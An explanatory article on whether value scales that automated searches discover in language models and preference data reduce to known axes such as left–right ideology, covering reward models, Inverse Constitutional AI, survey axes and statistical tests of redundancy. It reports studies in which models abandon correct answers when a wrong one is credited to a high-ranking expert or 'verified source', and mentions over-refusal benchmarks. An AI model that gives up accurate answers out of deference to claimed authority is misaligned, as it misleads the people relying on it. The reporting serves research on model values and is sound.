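# Whether automatically discovered value dimensions reduce to known axes such as left–right ideology

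## What a value dimension is and how a program finds one

A value dimension is a scale along which AI models, people or texts differ in what they treat as good, important or permissible. Social scientists have measured a few such scales for decades, and the best known is political left–right. An established axis is a value dimension with a published definition and a fixed set of questions or codes for scoring people on it. In open-ended discovery, a program searches the behaviour of AI systems for value differences without starting from a fixed list of values or questions. These searches often return scales with unfamiliar names, and it can be hard to tell whether such a scale is new or is an established axis under a different name.

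Suppose an audit reports that a model rewards "deference to credentialed experts". Between two answers of similar quality, the model favours the one that sides with the doctor or the professor. A critic replies that this is just left–right ideology under another name. There is some evidence for this in the United States, where party is a rough stand-in for left and right. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ confidence in scientists* (2026) reports that 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans have at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists.

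The auditor can answer that the link between party and trust can reverse, so the two are hardly the same thing. *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States* (Schulman, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) found that fifty years ago Republicans trusted scientists more than Democrats did. Trust in official information, a related but different attitude, has changed much faster. AP-NORC (2026) reported that between 2024 and 2026 the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% to 49%, while the Democratic share fell from 72% to 41%. The critic may still say that the model learned from recent text, where the present link is what matters.

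If the critic is right, a political questionnaire would have provided the same information with less work, and a developer who corrects the model's political slant will also correct the deference. If not, a model can score in the exact centre of a political test and still side with the surveyor against the tenant every time, and the results won't show it.

The audit is invented, but its finding is plausible. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 models exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine, with an added line in which a person of stated rank endorsed an answer. Wrong endorsements generally swayed the models more when the endorser ranked higher. One small DeepSeek model lost 2 percentage points of accuracy on medical questions when the endorser was a first-year student and 36 points when it was a board-certified physician. This deference is more than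 a general tendency to agree with users. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) found that a note crediting a wrong answer to a "verified source" overturned 45 to 88% of previously correct answers in seven of eight models. In three model families, they could suppress this deference while leaving most of the models' agreement with users intact. Both experiments used questions with right answers, so they are weak evidence about values. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) is more relevant because it found that moral judgments also shift depending on whether a belief is attributed to human experts, friends or other models.

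### The models and records that a search examines

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of that further training relies on preference data, which record the response a judge preferred out of two or more. The judge is usually a person and sometimes another model.

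A reward model learns from such records to score responses as the judges would, and developers then use its scores to train other models. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual mathematical form, the Bradley–Terry model. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a judge prefers A is e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)). This probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so equal scores mean even odds, and a two-point lead means that A wins about 88% of the time. A search is needed because a reward model can predict very well that a judge will pick the doctor's answer without showing whether the doctor, the length or the tone decided it.

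Developers also write some of the values down in a constitution, a set of principles they use to train a model. In *Claude's Constitution*, for example, the AI company Anthropic describes the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the text directly in training, including to rank responses. Anthropic warns in the document that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. A search can therefore find values that no one wrote into the constitution, as well as values that judges introduced through their choices.

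### Four steps from text to a named scale

Most searches share four steps: collect text or judgments, turn them into numbers, compress the numbers, and name the result. Psychologists worked much like this long before language models took over most of the work. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how these psychologists gathered value words from dictionaries, removed synonyms, had people rate themselves and each other, and looked for the few factors behind the ratings.

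For example, suppose a runner asks what to do about a knee that has hurt for a month. The runner gets six answers, and a reward model scores each one.

| Answer, in brief | Appeals to experts | Appeals to own judgment | Bulleted lines | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See a specialist and do as you are told | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Follow the sports-medicine guideline | 4 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Ask a doctor, then adjust the plan yourself | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
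| Cut your mileage, and see a doctor if it persists | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Experiment until it stops hurting | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Trust your own body | 0 | 4 | 8 | 1 |

**Collecting.** The collected data limit which dimensions a program can find. All six answers concern a knee, so they cannot show whether the reward model also favours economists over voters. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "measurable preferences" for the features that vary between the responses a judge compares. If both responses in every pair are secular, or both are traditional, the judgments cannot reveal a preference between the two outlooks.

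The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets both asked annotators to start conversations about values, but they collected the responses differently. PRISM drew its responses independently from 21 models, and they differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment had a single model write four responses with diverse values, and these differed in content, such as whether they raised environmental issues or social justice. A program searching PRISM alone would therefore have been much less likely to find an environmental value, whatever the annotators believed.

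The table represents text with simple counts, but real searches more often use embeddings. A neural network converts each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Movva and colleagues subtract one response's embedding from the other's to represent how the two responses differ. Ye and colleagues instead had language models score text for named values. Their table had a row for each of 693 "subjects", where a subject was one of 33 language models given one of 21 prompts that steered its values.

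Principal component analysis compresses a table by finding the weighted combination of columns that captures the most variation, then the combination that captures most of what is left. In the three text columns above, the largest component is the number of bulleted lines, a feature of layout, which accounts for 64% of the variation. The other 36% lies along a scale of expert appeals minus appeals to one's own judgment, on which the six answers score 4, 4, 2, −2, −4 and −4. Ye and colleagues applied the same technique to their 693 subjects and found five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality.

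A sparse autoencoder is a small network that instead rewrites each dense list of numbers as a few active features from a larger list it has learned. Movva and colleagues chose 32 features per dataset, with about four active for any one pair of responses. Six answers are far too few to train such a network, but from many thousands like them it might learn one feature for mentioning a professional and another for bulleted lists. It would then represent the guideline answer with those two features alone.

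**Naming.** At this point the scale is only a column of numbers. To name it, researchers usually show another language model some items with extreme values and ask how they differ. Given the specialist and guideline answers alongside the two do-it-yourself ones, the model might well write "deference to credentialed experts", but "caution about injury" or "trust in medicine" would fit the six answers just as well.

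Movva and colleagues test their names for this reason. Given only a feature's name, a language model marks which response in each of 300 new pairs shows more of the feature. The name is kept if those marks correlate significantly with the feature's actual values. The test filters out names that fit a few extreme examples but little else. It cannot distinguish between two names whose meanings always occur together in the data, which could easily be true of "expertise" and "ideology".

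Some methods introduce words earlier in the process. *From Weights to Words* (2026) prompts a language model for the reasons behind choices, groups those reasons, names the dimension each group shares, and then scores the options on each dimension. Each dimension becomes a named direction in embedding space.

An audit must also calculate how much each scale affects the reward, because answers can differ on a scale that has little effect on the reward model's scores. In the table, the two answers at the expert end have an average score of 5.5, and the two at the opposite end average 0.5. Layout accounts for more of the variation in the text but affects the reward less, since answers with eight bulleted lines average 3.5 and answers with none average 2.5. Movva and colleagues make this comparison with a regression that holds response length constant, and they call a feature that predicts the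 judge's choice an "expressed preference".

### Clusters, dimensions and matters of style

Many searches produce clusters, which are groups of similar items, rather than dimensions, which are scales with two ends. The common k-means method picks a set number of centres, assigns every item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its items and repeats until nothing changes. With two groups and no layout column, it would put the three most expert-minded answers above in one group and the other three in the second. "Ask a doctor, then adjust the plan yourself" would share a group with "see a specialist and do as you are told", and the grouping would not record the difference between them.

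A cluster also lacks an opposite. If a cluster contains answers that defer to experts, the alternative could be the runner's own judgment, majority opinion, folk remedies or a religious authority. Each alternative makes a different scale, and there is no reason to expect them all to line up equally well with left and right. The critic's claim that a dimension reduces to left–right is probably stronger for "experts versus religious authority" than for "experts versus the runner's own trial and error". This problem arises often because, as *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) notes, bottom-up studies of values commonly cluster embeddings and attach labels afterwards. Someone then has to choose the opposite end before comparing the scale with an established axis.

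Ye and colleagues, following the psychological literature, describe values as broad, stable beliefs about what matters in life that motivate action and hold across situations. By this definition, a dimension that captures a liking for bulleted lists is not a value dimension, but searches of preference data find many such stylistic preferences. In Community Alignment, annotators differed most over whether they preferred responses in paragraphs or lists. Other preferences are harder to classify. PRISM's annotators favoured a neutral, formal tone on contentious subjects and disliked responses that declined to give any opinion, which could be a taste in prose or a view about how to treat disagreement.

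A dimension's name can misrepresent what it measures. Movva and colleagues found that emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning in Community Alignment by 34 percentage points, one of the strongest effects they found there. The annotators seem to have been marking down irrelevance rather than expressing a right-leaning political value. Three quarters of them placed themselves at the centre or on the left, and when the researchers read the examples, sustainability mostly had nothing to do with what the user had asked. By the same standard, the audit's "deference to credentialed experts" counts as a value only if it recurs well beyond questions about sore knees, in both moral and practical questions.

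### Inverse Constitutional AI

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) presented an early method for turning preference data into written principles. Ordinary constitutional training uses principles to produce judgments. This method works in reverse, searching for the list of at most n principles that best lets a language model reproduce a given set of judgments.

Their procedure names possible dimensions before testing them. A language model looks at each pair of responses and the judge's choice between them, then proposes principles that might explain the choice. The program converts the principles into embeddings, groups near-duplicates with k-means and keeps one at random from each group. A language model then applies every remaining principle to the data. The program discards principles that predict the judge's choice wrongly more often than correctly,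 and those that apply to fewer than a tenth of the comparisons.

On artificial data built with hidden preferences for cats over dogs, green over blue and lemon over raspberry ice cream, the resulting principles often came close to the hidden rules. For real data, Findeis and colleagues picked out by hand the principles that looked like biases and checked them against some 13,000 human preferences. A principle favouring numbered lists matched the annotators' choice in 73% of the cases where it applied in one dataset and 72% in another. Annotators also slightly favoured overly long responses. Because the researchers were looking for biases, these results don't represent everything in the data, but they fit the pattern that layout and length are easy to find.

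Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that a list of principles does not settle what to do when the principles conflict. Given the same list, a language model judge and a simple majority vote of the principles agreed on only 73% of comparisons. The wording of the principles is also ambiguous. When two different models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed about 73% of the time on which response it favoured, while repeated runs of a single model agreed about 81% of the time.

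Describing preferences in words also loses information. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and Haupt, 2026) compared written criteria with models trained directly on human choices in seven creative fields. The directly trained models matched people more closely, often where they disagreed with the written criteria. Similarly, Movva and colleagues' named features recovered about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing. Part of what a reward model has learned may therefore never get a name that someone can compare with "left" or "right".

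Findeis and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that matters most for the audit. Their principles correlate with the judges' choices, but this does not show that the judges used them, and several quite different constitutions may explain the same data equally well. In the knee example, "Prefer the answer that defers to a credentialed expert" and "prefer the answer that is careful about injury" would both reproduce most of the scores. Telling these two principles apart would require questions on which experts recommend the riskier course, rather than more answers about knees.

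## The established axes and how far they overlap

To test the critic's claim that "deference to credentialed experts" is left–right ideology under another name, a researcher has to choose a measure of left and right. Several exist, and they don't always agree. The same is true of the other established axes that a discovered dimension might match. The table lists the main axes and paraphrases an item from each.

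| Axis | What it measures | An item, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Left–right | Overall political position | Where do you stand between "left" and "right"? |
| Political compass, economic | Collective control of the economy against free markets | Freer markets make freer people |
| Political compass, social | Personal liberty against authority | Abortion should be illegal unless the woman's life is at risk |
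| Traditional versus secular-rational | Attachment to religion, nation and obedience | How important is God in your life? |
| Survival versus self-expression | Concern for security against trust, tolerance and participation | Can you trust most people? |
| Care | Concern for those who suffer | Compassion for the suffering is a crucial virtue |
| Fairness as equality | Concern for equal outcomes | The world would be better if everyone earned the same |
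| Fairness as proportionality | Concern that rewards match effort | People who work harder should end up with more money |
| Loyalty | Commitment to one's group | Children should learn loyalty to their country |
| Authority | Respect for tradition and rank | Societies should cherish their traditional values |
| Purity | Concern for sanctity and self-restraint | Chastity is an important virtue |

### Left and right

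Surveys usually measure left–right ideology with a single question that asks respondents to place themselves between "left" and "right", or in the United States between "very liberal" and "very conservative". Respondents decide for themselves what these labels mean, and Castilla-Estévez (2026), in *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA*, describes how the meanings differ between countries. In much of western Europe, the labels recall a long conflict between socialists and defenders of capitalism and tradition. In former communist countries, nationalist and socialist positions tend to fall on the same side, opposite liberal and globalist ones. In Taiwan, relations with China are part of the divide.

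Researchers can also infer a left–right position from behaviour. In the early 1980s the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed NOMINATE, a program that places members of the US Congress on a map using only their recorded votes. In its model, each member has a preferred point on the map, each vote has one point for "yes" and one for "no", and members usually choose whichever is nearer their own. The program searches for the positions that make the actual votes most probable.

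NOMINATE's first dimension is recognisably left–right, even though the program uses no party labels or bill text and was not instructed to look for ideology. It is therefore a rediscovery in the strict sense. This dimension alone correctly predicts more than 80% of individual votes over most of American history. A second dimension has mattered mainly when slavery or civil rights divided the parties internally.

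Legislators are unusual, however, because party leaders bundle positions together to build coalitions and members have reasons to vote with their party. Ordinary voters are much less consistent. The political scientist Philip Converse found that in the 1950s, an American's left-wing or right-wing position on one issue usually did not predict their position on another. Politically engaged Americans have since become more consistent. Outside the United States, even two dimensions may be too few, and one analysis of German voters found that at least four were necessary to represent all the parties adequately.

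Researchers still disagree about whether one dimension is enough. In Castilla-Estévez's summary of the debate, Jost and colleagues hold that people absorb cross-cutting disputes into a single left–right dimension. Feldman and Johnston reply that explaining policy preferences requires at least two dimensions, one economic and one social.

### The political compass

The Political Compass, an online questionnaire that first appeared in 2001, assumes two dimensions. It presents 62 statements with four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and returns an economic and a social coordinate, each between −10 and +10.

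The scoring formula is secret, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reconstructed it in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. They submitted 372 random sets of answers to the website and calculated how much each answer must have counted. The formula they fitted to 322 of these sets reproduced the coordinates of the other 50 almost exactly.

In their reconstruction, 18 statements affect only the economic coordinate and 43 affect only the social one. The remaining statement, that a genuine free market needs restrictions on monopoly-building multinationals, affects neither, though it sounds like a good test of economic views. Moving from one extreme answer to the other shifts the relevant coordinate by an average of 1.11 points for economic statements and 0.47 for social ones. Both axes therefore span about 20 points (18 × 1.11 and 43 × 0.47), but the economic score depends on fewer, more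 heavily weighted statements, so random answering produces 2.5 times as much variance on the economic axis as on the social one.

Each statement counts towards at most one axis, so the compass would return two coordinates even if a population's economic and social views were perfectly correlated. The designers chose to use two axes, so their number is not evidence that opinion has two dimensions. The centre is also ambiguous. Debevc and colleagues point out that it need not be the average position of any public, and that random answers average out to it too.

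### The Inglehart–Welzel dimensions

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel extracted their two dimensions from ten indicators in the World Values Survey, which has interviewed people around the world in successive waves since the early 1980s.

Five of these mainly define the traditional versus secular-rational axis: the importance of God, respect for authority, national pride, views on abortion, and whether children should learn obedience and faith or independence and determination. The other five mainly define the survival versus self-expression axis: happiness, trust in other people, willingness to sign a petition, acceptance of homosexuality, and post-materialism, which means ranking free speech and a say in decisions above order and stable prices.

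Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, set out the scoring. The analyst puts all ten answers on a common scale and runs a principal component analysis. The next step is a varimax rotation, which turns the two main components until each depends heavily on some indicators and very little on the others. The rotated components become map coordinates through two fixed formulas:

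- survival versus self-expression = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38
- traditional versus secular-rational = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A country's position is the weighted average of its respondents' scores.

In the analysis that Greco and colleagues describe, the two components account for 39% of the variation among individuals. Inglehart and Welzel report more than 70% among countries. The country figure is higher largely because averaging removes differences among people in the same country. An axis that separates Sweden from Algeria very well can be a poor guide to how two Swedes differ, so a discovered dimension might match the map for countries but not for individuals.

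This form of rotation also keeps the two axes uncorrelated across the individuals in the analysis. Their independence therefore comes from the method, and within a particular country secular people may still be more likely than religious people to value self-expression.

### The moral foundations

Moral Foundations Theory first proposed that moral judgments grow out of a few evolved concerns that each culture develops in its own way, and its questionnaire came later. The original five concerns, or foundations, are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Psychologists call care and fairness "individualizing" because they protect individuals, and the other three "binding" because they hold groups together. The theory later added a sixth foundation, liberty, but the main questionnaire never included it and recent versions of the theory have dropped it.

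The standard form of the first Moral Foundations Questionnaire had 30 items. Its successor has 36. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them on a five-point scale, and the score for a foundation is the average of its six items. The successor also divides fairness into equality and proportionality. This matters for comparisons with politics because someone who wants equal incomes and someone who wants income to follow effort may both care deeply about fairness but will probably disagree about taxes.

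The questionnaire's results also depend on how it is scored. Suppose two people are scored on the original five foundations. Both score 4 on care and fairness, but the first scores 2 on each of the three binding foundations and the second scores 5. Some researchers subtract each person's overall average, here 2.8 and 4.6, which changes their care scores to +1.2 and −0.6. PsyPost's *Researchers uncover different hierarchies of moral concern among liberals and conservatives* describes a study in which these relative scores separated liberals from conservatives more clearly than raw scores did. A discovered dimension could therefore match "care" under one scoring rule and not under the other.

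### Isms from a dictionary

In 2000 the psychologist Gerard Saucier published a study that closely resembles open-ended discovery, but with people instead of language models. He collected words ending in "-ism" from an English dictionary, asked people how much they agreed with the definitions, and used factor analysis, which is related to principal component analysis, to find the broad dimensions behind their answers.

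One of the resulting factors combined traditional religion with respect for authority, and it correlated strongly with existing measures of conservatism. A second reflected unrestrained self-interest. A third combined support for shared civic institutions with trust in reason, and a fourth was a personal, mystical spirituality with no obvious place on a left–right scale. The search therefore found a familiar axis and others that a political questionnaire would have missed, but it could not find beliefs that have no "-ism" word.

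### Moral foundations compared with left and right

The moral foundations are related to left–right ideology, though the two are measured with different questionnaires. In *Moral foundations and political orientation*, Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2021) combined 89 samples containing 33,804 independent participants and a further 192,870 visitors to YourMorals.org, a research website. They confirmed the basic pattern that liberals score higher on the individualizing foundations and conservatives on the binding ones. The correlations were inflated among the website's visitors, partly because they were more interested in politics.

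Castilla-Estévez repeated the exercise outside the United States with 96,851 people from 89 countries, Hong Kong and Taiwan. A positive correlation here means that people who score higher on a foundation tend to describe themselves as more right-wing or conservative.

| Foundation | Average correlation | Variation shared with self-placement |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.15 | 2% |
| Fairness | −0.24 | 6% |
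| Loyalty | 0.28 | 8% |
| Authority | 0.39 | 15% |
| Purity | 0.36 | 13% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. The five foundations together would probably explain more of the variance than any one of them, and measurement error lowers all of these figures. Still, even authority, the closest match, is far from equivalent to left–right ideology.

The result also depends on how researchers label the political scale. Kivikangas, Lönnqvist and Ravaja asked a representative sample of Finns to place themselves on both a liberal–conservative scale and a left–right scale. Conservatism on the first scale was associated with all three binding foundations and had almost no relation to care or fairness. Left–right placement was related to every foundation except purity. A dimension made up largely of purity concerns would therefore look political only to a researcher who used the liberal–conservative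 scale. The larger meta-analysis is consistent with this, since the binding foundations correlated more strongly with social conservatism than with economic conservatism.

Some of the overlap arises because the scales include items on the same topics, which makes them correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated. Abortion counts towards both the compass's social axis and the traditional versus secular-rational axis. Respect for authority is both an indicator on the Inglehart–Welzel map and a moral foundation.

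### How many dimensions American opinion has

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides recent evidence on how well a single axis describes the American public. Its dataset, PARETO, records what 7,434 Americans thought of AI answers to political questions, along with their own positions. Each person took a side on four issues drawn at random from a list of 20 that included abortion, gun control, labour unions and the death penalty.

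When the researchers ran a principal component analysis on these positions, the first component was the liberal–conservative axis. The second showed "almost as much variation", and positions on labour unions and the death penalty lay closer to it than to the first. Most participants gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers.

This evidence against a single axis is weaker than it looks, because each person answered only four of the 20 questions, leaving 80% of the table empty. Principal component analysis needs a full table or a correlation for each pair of issues. A common remedy is to fill each gap with the average answer to that issue. Here, that would shrink every correlation to about a sixth of its true size, because a person who answered one issue had only a 3 in 19 chance of answering any given other issue.

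The effect on the components is easy to calculate in a simplified case where all pairs of issues have the same true correlation.

| True correlation | Answers | First component | Each other component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Complete | 33.5% | 3.5% |
| 0.3 | Gaps filled with averages | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.1 | Complete | 14.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | Gaps filled with averages | 6.5% | 4.9% |

In the first case, a nearly tenfold lead shrinks to a twofold one, although nobody's opinions have changed. With weaker correlations, the second component would hold almost as much variation as the first. Stray and colleagues attribute the clusters in their plot to the study's design, in which each participant answered only four questions. Calculating each correlation only from people who answered questions on both issues, about 235 per pair, would give a sounder estimate. The data are public, so other researchers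 can do this.

The mixed answers are also weaker evidence than they seem. If every participant were on one side of a single axis, and each answer had an 80% chance of matching that side, about 59% of participants would still give at least one answer from each side.

PARETO shows that left–right is the main axis in American opinion and that some issues are only loosely related to it, but the size of the second dimension remains uncertain. After the researchers coded the answers as liberal or conservative, all the correlations between issues were positive, which supports a general left–right tendency. The issues differed in how closely they followed it. Only 15% of the people the researchers recruited were moderates, so the sample probably makes Americans look more divided along this axis than they are.

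### Differences between countries and between voters

In most countries, people with right-wing cultural views do not tend to hold right-wing economic views, even though both count as part of the left–right axis. Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2019) tested this using World Values Survey answers from 325,802 people in 99 countries, collected between 1989 and 2014. Their cultural measures covered sexual morality (abortion and homosexuality), immigration and women's role in the workforce. Their economic measures covered social welfare and private versus government ownership of business.

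| Cultural and economic measures | Average correlation within countries | Countries with a significant positive correlation | Countries with a significant negative correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual morality and welfare | −0.027 | 15.3% | 37.8% |
| Sexual morality and ownership | −0.023 | 20.8% | 35.4% |
| Immigration and welfare | −0.046 | 11.1% | 46.9% |
| Immigration and ownership | −0.058 | 7.4% | 58.0% |
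| Women's role and welfare | −0.013 | 12.2% | 36.7% |
| Women's role and ownership | −0.023 | 8.2% | 34.0% |

If left–right were a single dimension everywhere, the positive column would dominate. For every pair of measures, negative correlations were more common.

The average correlation between sexual morality and welfare is about −0.03, and a standard correction for measurement error would move it only to about −0.06. The correction is relevant because random error pulls correlations towards zero, and these short survey measures were noisy. The two welfare questions correlated at only 0.22 with each other. Random error also cannot explain why significant negative correlations outnumber positive ones.

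Malka and colleagues suggest that many people organise their views around protection versus freedom. In their data, people with a strong need for security and certainty leaned right on culture and left on economics, as did people with less education or income. Such people may want traditional norms to protect their way of life and the state to protect their living standards, but choosing a side on the left–right axis means giving up one of the two.

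The pattern is strongest in former communist countries, 52% to 84% of which had a significant negative correlation, depending on the pair of measures. By contrast, right-wing views went together mainly among politically engaged people in developed or less traditional countries, and even there only slightly. This is probably because these people hear from parties and the media which positions belong together.

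Economic and social conservatism are not interchangeable, even where they correlate strongly. When psychologists held social conservatism constant in such samples, positive correlations between economic conservatism and other measures became negative.

Kivikangas and colleagues found that the links between morality and politics similarly varied between countries, between Black and White respondents, and with political interest. Outside the United States, Castilla-Estévez found that fairness was more closely tied to politics in countries with stronger self-expression values, and that purity was less closely tied in more traditional countries.

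A "known axis" is therefore a group of overlapping measures, and the critic of the audit has to say which measure they mean and in which population. Suppose people who defer to experts also tend to be culturally left-wing. Among politically engaged Americans, they would probably lean left on economics too, and the critic could reasonably call the deference left-wing. In a former communist country, such people might well favour free markets, and they would score as right-wing on a questionnaire about taxes and ownership.

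## What it means for a new dimension to reduce to an old one

The claim that a new dimension is "just left–right ideology" could mean four different things, even after the critic has chosen a measure of left and right and a population. The table lists these meanings as they apply to the audit's scale, which measures deference to credentialed experts.

| Claim | What has to be true | Test |
|---|---|---|
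| Same meaning | "Deference to experts" and "left–right" are two names for one value | Compare the definitions and the questions |
| Statistical redundancy | A model's left–right score is enough to work out its deference score | Predict deference from left–right in models not used to fit the prediction |
| Predictive redundancy | For someone who knows the left–right score, the deference score does not improve forecasts of behaviour | Forecast behaviour with and without the deference score |
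| Common cause | One property of the model produces both scores | Change one by retraining and see whether the other moves |

Two measures can share a meaning but have little else in common. Psychologists use both questionnaires and laboratory tasks that are meant to measure self-control. *Sibling Constructs* (Lawson and Robins, 2021), a guide to overlapping psychological concepts, cites several studies that found the two kinds of score were not interchangeable. A language model could likewise endorse "trust your doctor" on a questionnaire and then side with the patient whenever a patient and doctor disagree.

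Two scores can also be correlated when they measure different things. Some benchmarks, which are standard tests with a scoring rule, measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others measure whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that models that scored well on refusal tended to score badly on over-refusal. Knowing one score would let you make a good guess at the other, but a developer would still want a model that did well on both.

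A liking for bulleted lists is redundant only in the predictive sense. It means something different from left–right, need not correlate with it and probably has separate causes, but it would add nothing to a forecast of how a model handles disputes between landlords and tenants.

Suppose that deference to doctors and support for regulation have a common cause, in that training a model to be more cautious raises both. The two scores could still be uncorrelated across existing models, because developers' training differs in many other ways that move the scores in opposite directions. Finding a common cause therefore requires an intervention, such as the training experiments that researchers now run on language models. Lawson and Robins suggest asking whether an experimenter can change one trait without changing the other.

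The claims are not completely independent. If left–right scores predicted deference scores perfectly, the deference scores could not improve on left–right scores in any forecast for the same models. Real predictions are never perfect, though, and the variation they leave unexplained can matter a great deal.

### Predicting the new scores from the old

Testing for statistical redundancy starts with a regression, which finds the straight line that best predicts one score from another:

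- deference = a + b × left–right + residual
- R² = 1 − (variance of the residual ÷ variance of deference)

R² is the share of the variation in deference that left–right accounts for. With a single predictor, it equals the squared correlation. Suppose the auditor scores 20 models on deference and left–right and finds a correlation of 0.60. Then R² is 0.36, so left–right accounts for 36% of the variation in deference, and the auditor could say that most of the new scale is new.

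That conclusion would be premature, because both scores contain random error. If the auditor asked different questions, each model's scores would change a little. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between models rather than random error. If the deference scale has a reliability of 0.8 and the left–right questionnaire 0.7, their scores would correlate at only √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75, even if they measured exactly the same thing.

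The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904, which Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, gives in its modern form:

- corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Here, dividing 0.60 by √0.56 gives about 0.80, which raises the shared variance from 36% to 64%. What the residual consists of can be worked out from the same numbers.

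| Part of the variance in deference scores | Share |
|---|---|
| Predicted by the left–right questionnaire | 36% |
| Related to left–right, but missed because the questionnaire is noisy | 15% |
| Random error in the deference scores | 20% |
| Real and unrelated to left–right | 29% |

Left–right ideology leaves 64% of the variance unexplained, and less than half of that residual is a real difference. On these figures, the critic is mostly right.

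Twenty models are far too few to settle the matter, however. The 95% confidence interval for the raw correlation of 0.60 runs from about 0.21 to 0.82. Correcting both ends for unreliability gives a range from 0.29 to above 1, the maximum possible correlation, so the true overlap could be anywhere from 8% to complete. Even with 160 models, the raw interval would run from 0.49 to 0.69.

These intervals also treat the models as independent, although models from the same developer often share training data and methods. Desai and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole model families, rather than single models, to calculate uncertainty.

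The reliabilities are also estimates, and Moss shows that the usual interval for a corrected correlation can be much too narrow because it ignores their uncertainty. In one of his examples, 100 people take two five-item scales, each with a reliability of 0.5, and the observed correlation is again 0.60. The corrected value is 1.2, which is impossible for a correlation. The usual interval runs from 0.95 to 1, which looks like proof that the scales are identical, while Moss's runs from 0.84 to 1.

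With enough known axes, a regression can make almost any new dimension look redundant. If the deference scores of 20 models are random numbers, regressing them on all eleven axes from the previous section will still give an average R² of 11/19, or 58%. To avoid this, the auditor can fit the regression on some models and calculate R² on others, preferably from different families. If the axes have no predictive value, R² on the held-out models will be around zero or negative.

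The auditor also has to check that the residual is repeatable, by measuring both scales again with new questions and recalculating the residual. If the figures in the table are right, the two sets of residuals should correlate at about 0.52. A correlation near zero would mean the residual was only noise.

Even if the deference scale measured exactly what the left–right questionnaire measures, with the same reliabilities, the two sets of residuals would still correlate at 0.16, because subtracting a noisy measure of left–right ideology leaves some of it behind. The auditor should therefore compare the observed correlation with 0.16 rather than with zero.

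### Comparing several dimensions at once

Searches often return several dimensions, and comparing them with the established axes one pair at a time can be misleading. Suppose a search returns two scales, one the sum of the political compass's economic and social scores and the other their difference. These scales only rotate the compass axes, so they contain no new information. But if the economic and social scores are uncorrelated across the models and equally spread out, each scale has a correlation of only 0.71 in absolute value with each compass axis, and every pairwise comparison leaves half the variance unexplained.

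Each scale can be represented as an arrow in a space with one coordinate per model, where the coordinate is the model's score minus the scale's average. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is the correlation between the scales, so a correlation of 0.60 is an angle of 53° and one of 0.80 is an angle of 37°. Two discovered scales define a plane, and so do the two compass axes. More generally, a set of scales defines a subspace.

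To compare the subspaces, a program finds the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, and records the angle between them. It then repeats this using only directions perpendicular to those it has already chosen. The recorded angles are called principal angles. If the columns of matrices D and A are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of DᵀA.

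In the rotated compass, both angles are zero. Angles of 0° and 90° would mean that the search had found one familiar dimension and one new one, even if both of its scales looked like a mix of the two.

Small samples can also force new scales to overlap with established axes. With twenty models, only 19 dimensions remain after the averages are removed. If a search returned ten scales, their subspace and that of the eleven established axes would have to share at least two directions exactly (10 + 11 − 19 = 2), regardless of what the scales measured.

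### Forecasting behaviour

A small residual can matter if it predicts what the auditor wants to forecast. Suppose that left–right accounts for 90% of the variance in deference, and that both are measured without error. Suppose also that how often a model sides with the surveyor against the tenant is uncorrelated with left–right but correlates at 0.8 with the residual. Left–right alone then explains none of the variance in this behaviour and deference alone explains 6%, but the two together explain 64%, because controlling for left–right isolates the residual.

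Researchers call this kind of improvement incremental validity, and they usually test for it by adding the new score to a regression that already contains the old one. If the new score is statistically significant, they conclude that it adds information the old one lacks. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) showed in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* that this conclusion is often wrong.

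Their example is ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. They simulated 120 summer days in which the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the relationship. When they instead controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, a correlation of 0.33 remained, so ice cream sales seemed to predict deaths "over and above" the heat. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, this false result appeared 92% of the time.

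Controlling for a noisy left–right questionnaire in an audit would likewise remove only some of the influence of ideology, and the audit would wrongly attribute the rest to the deference scale.

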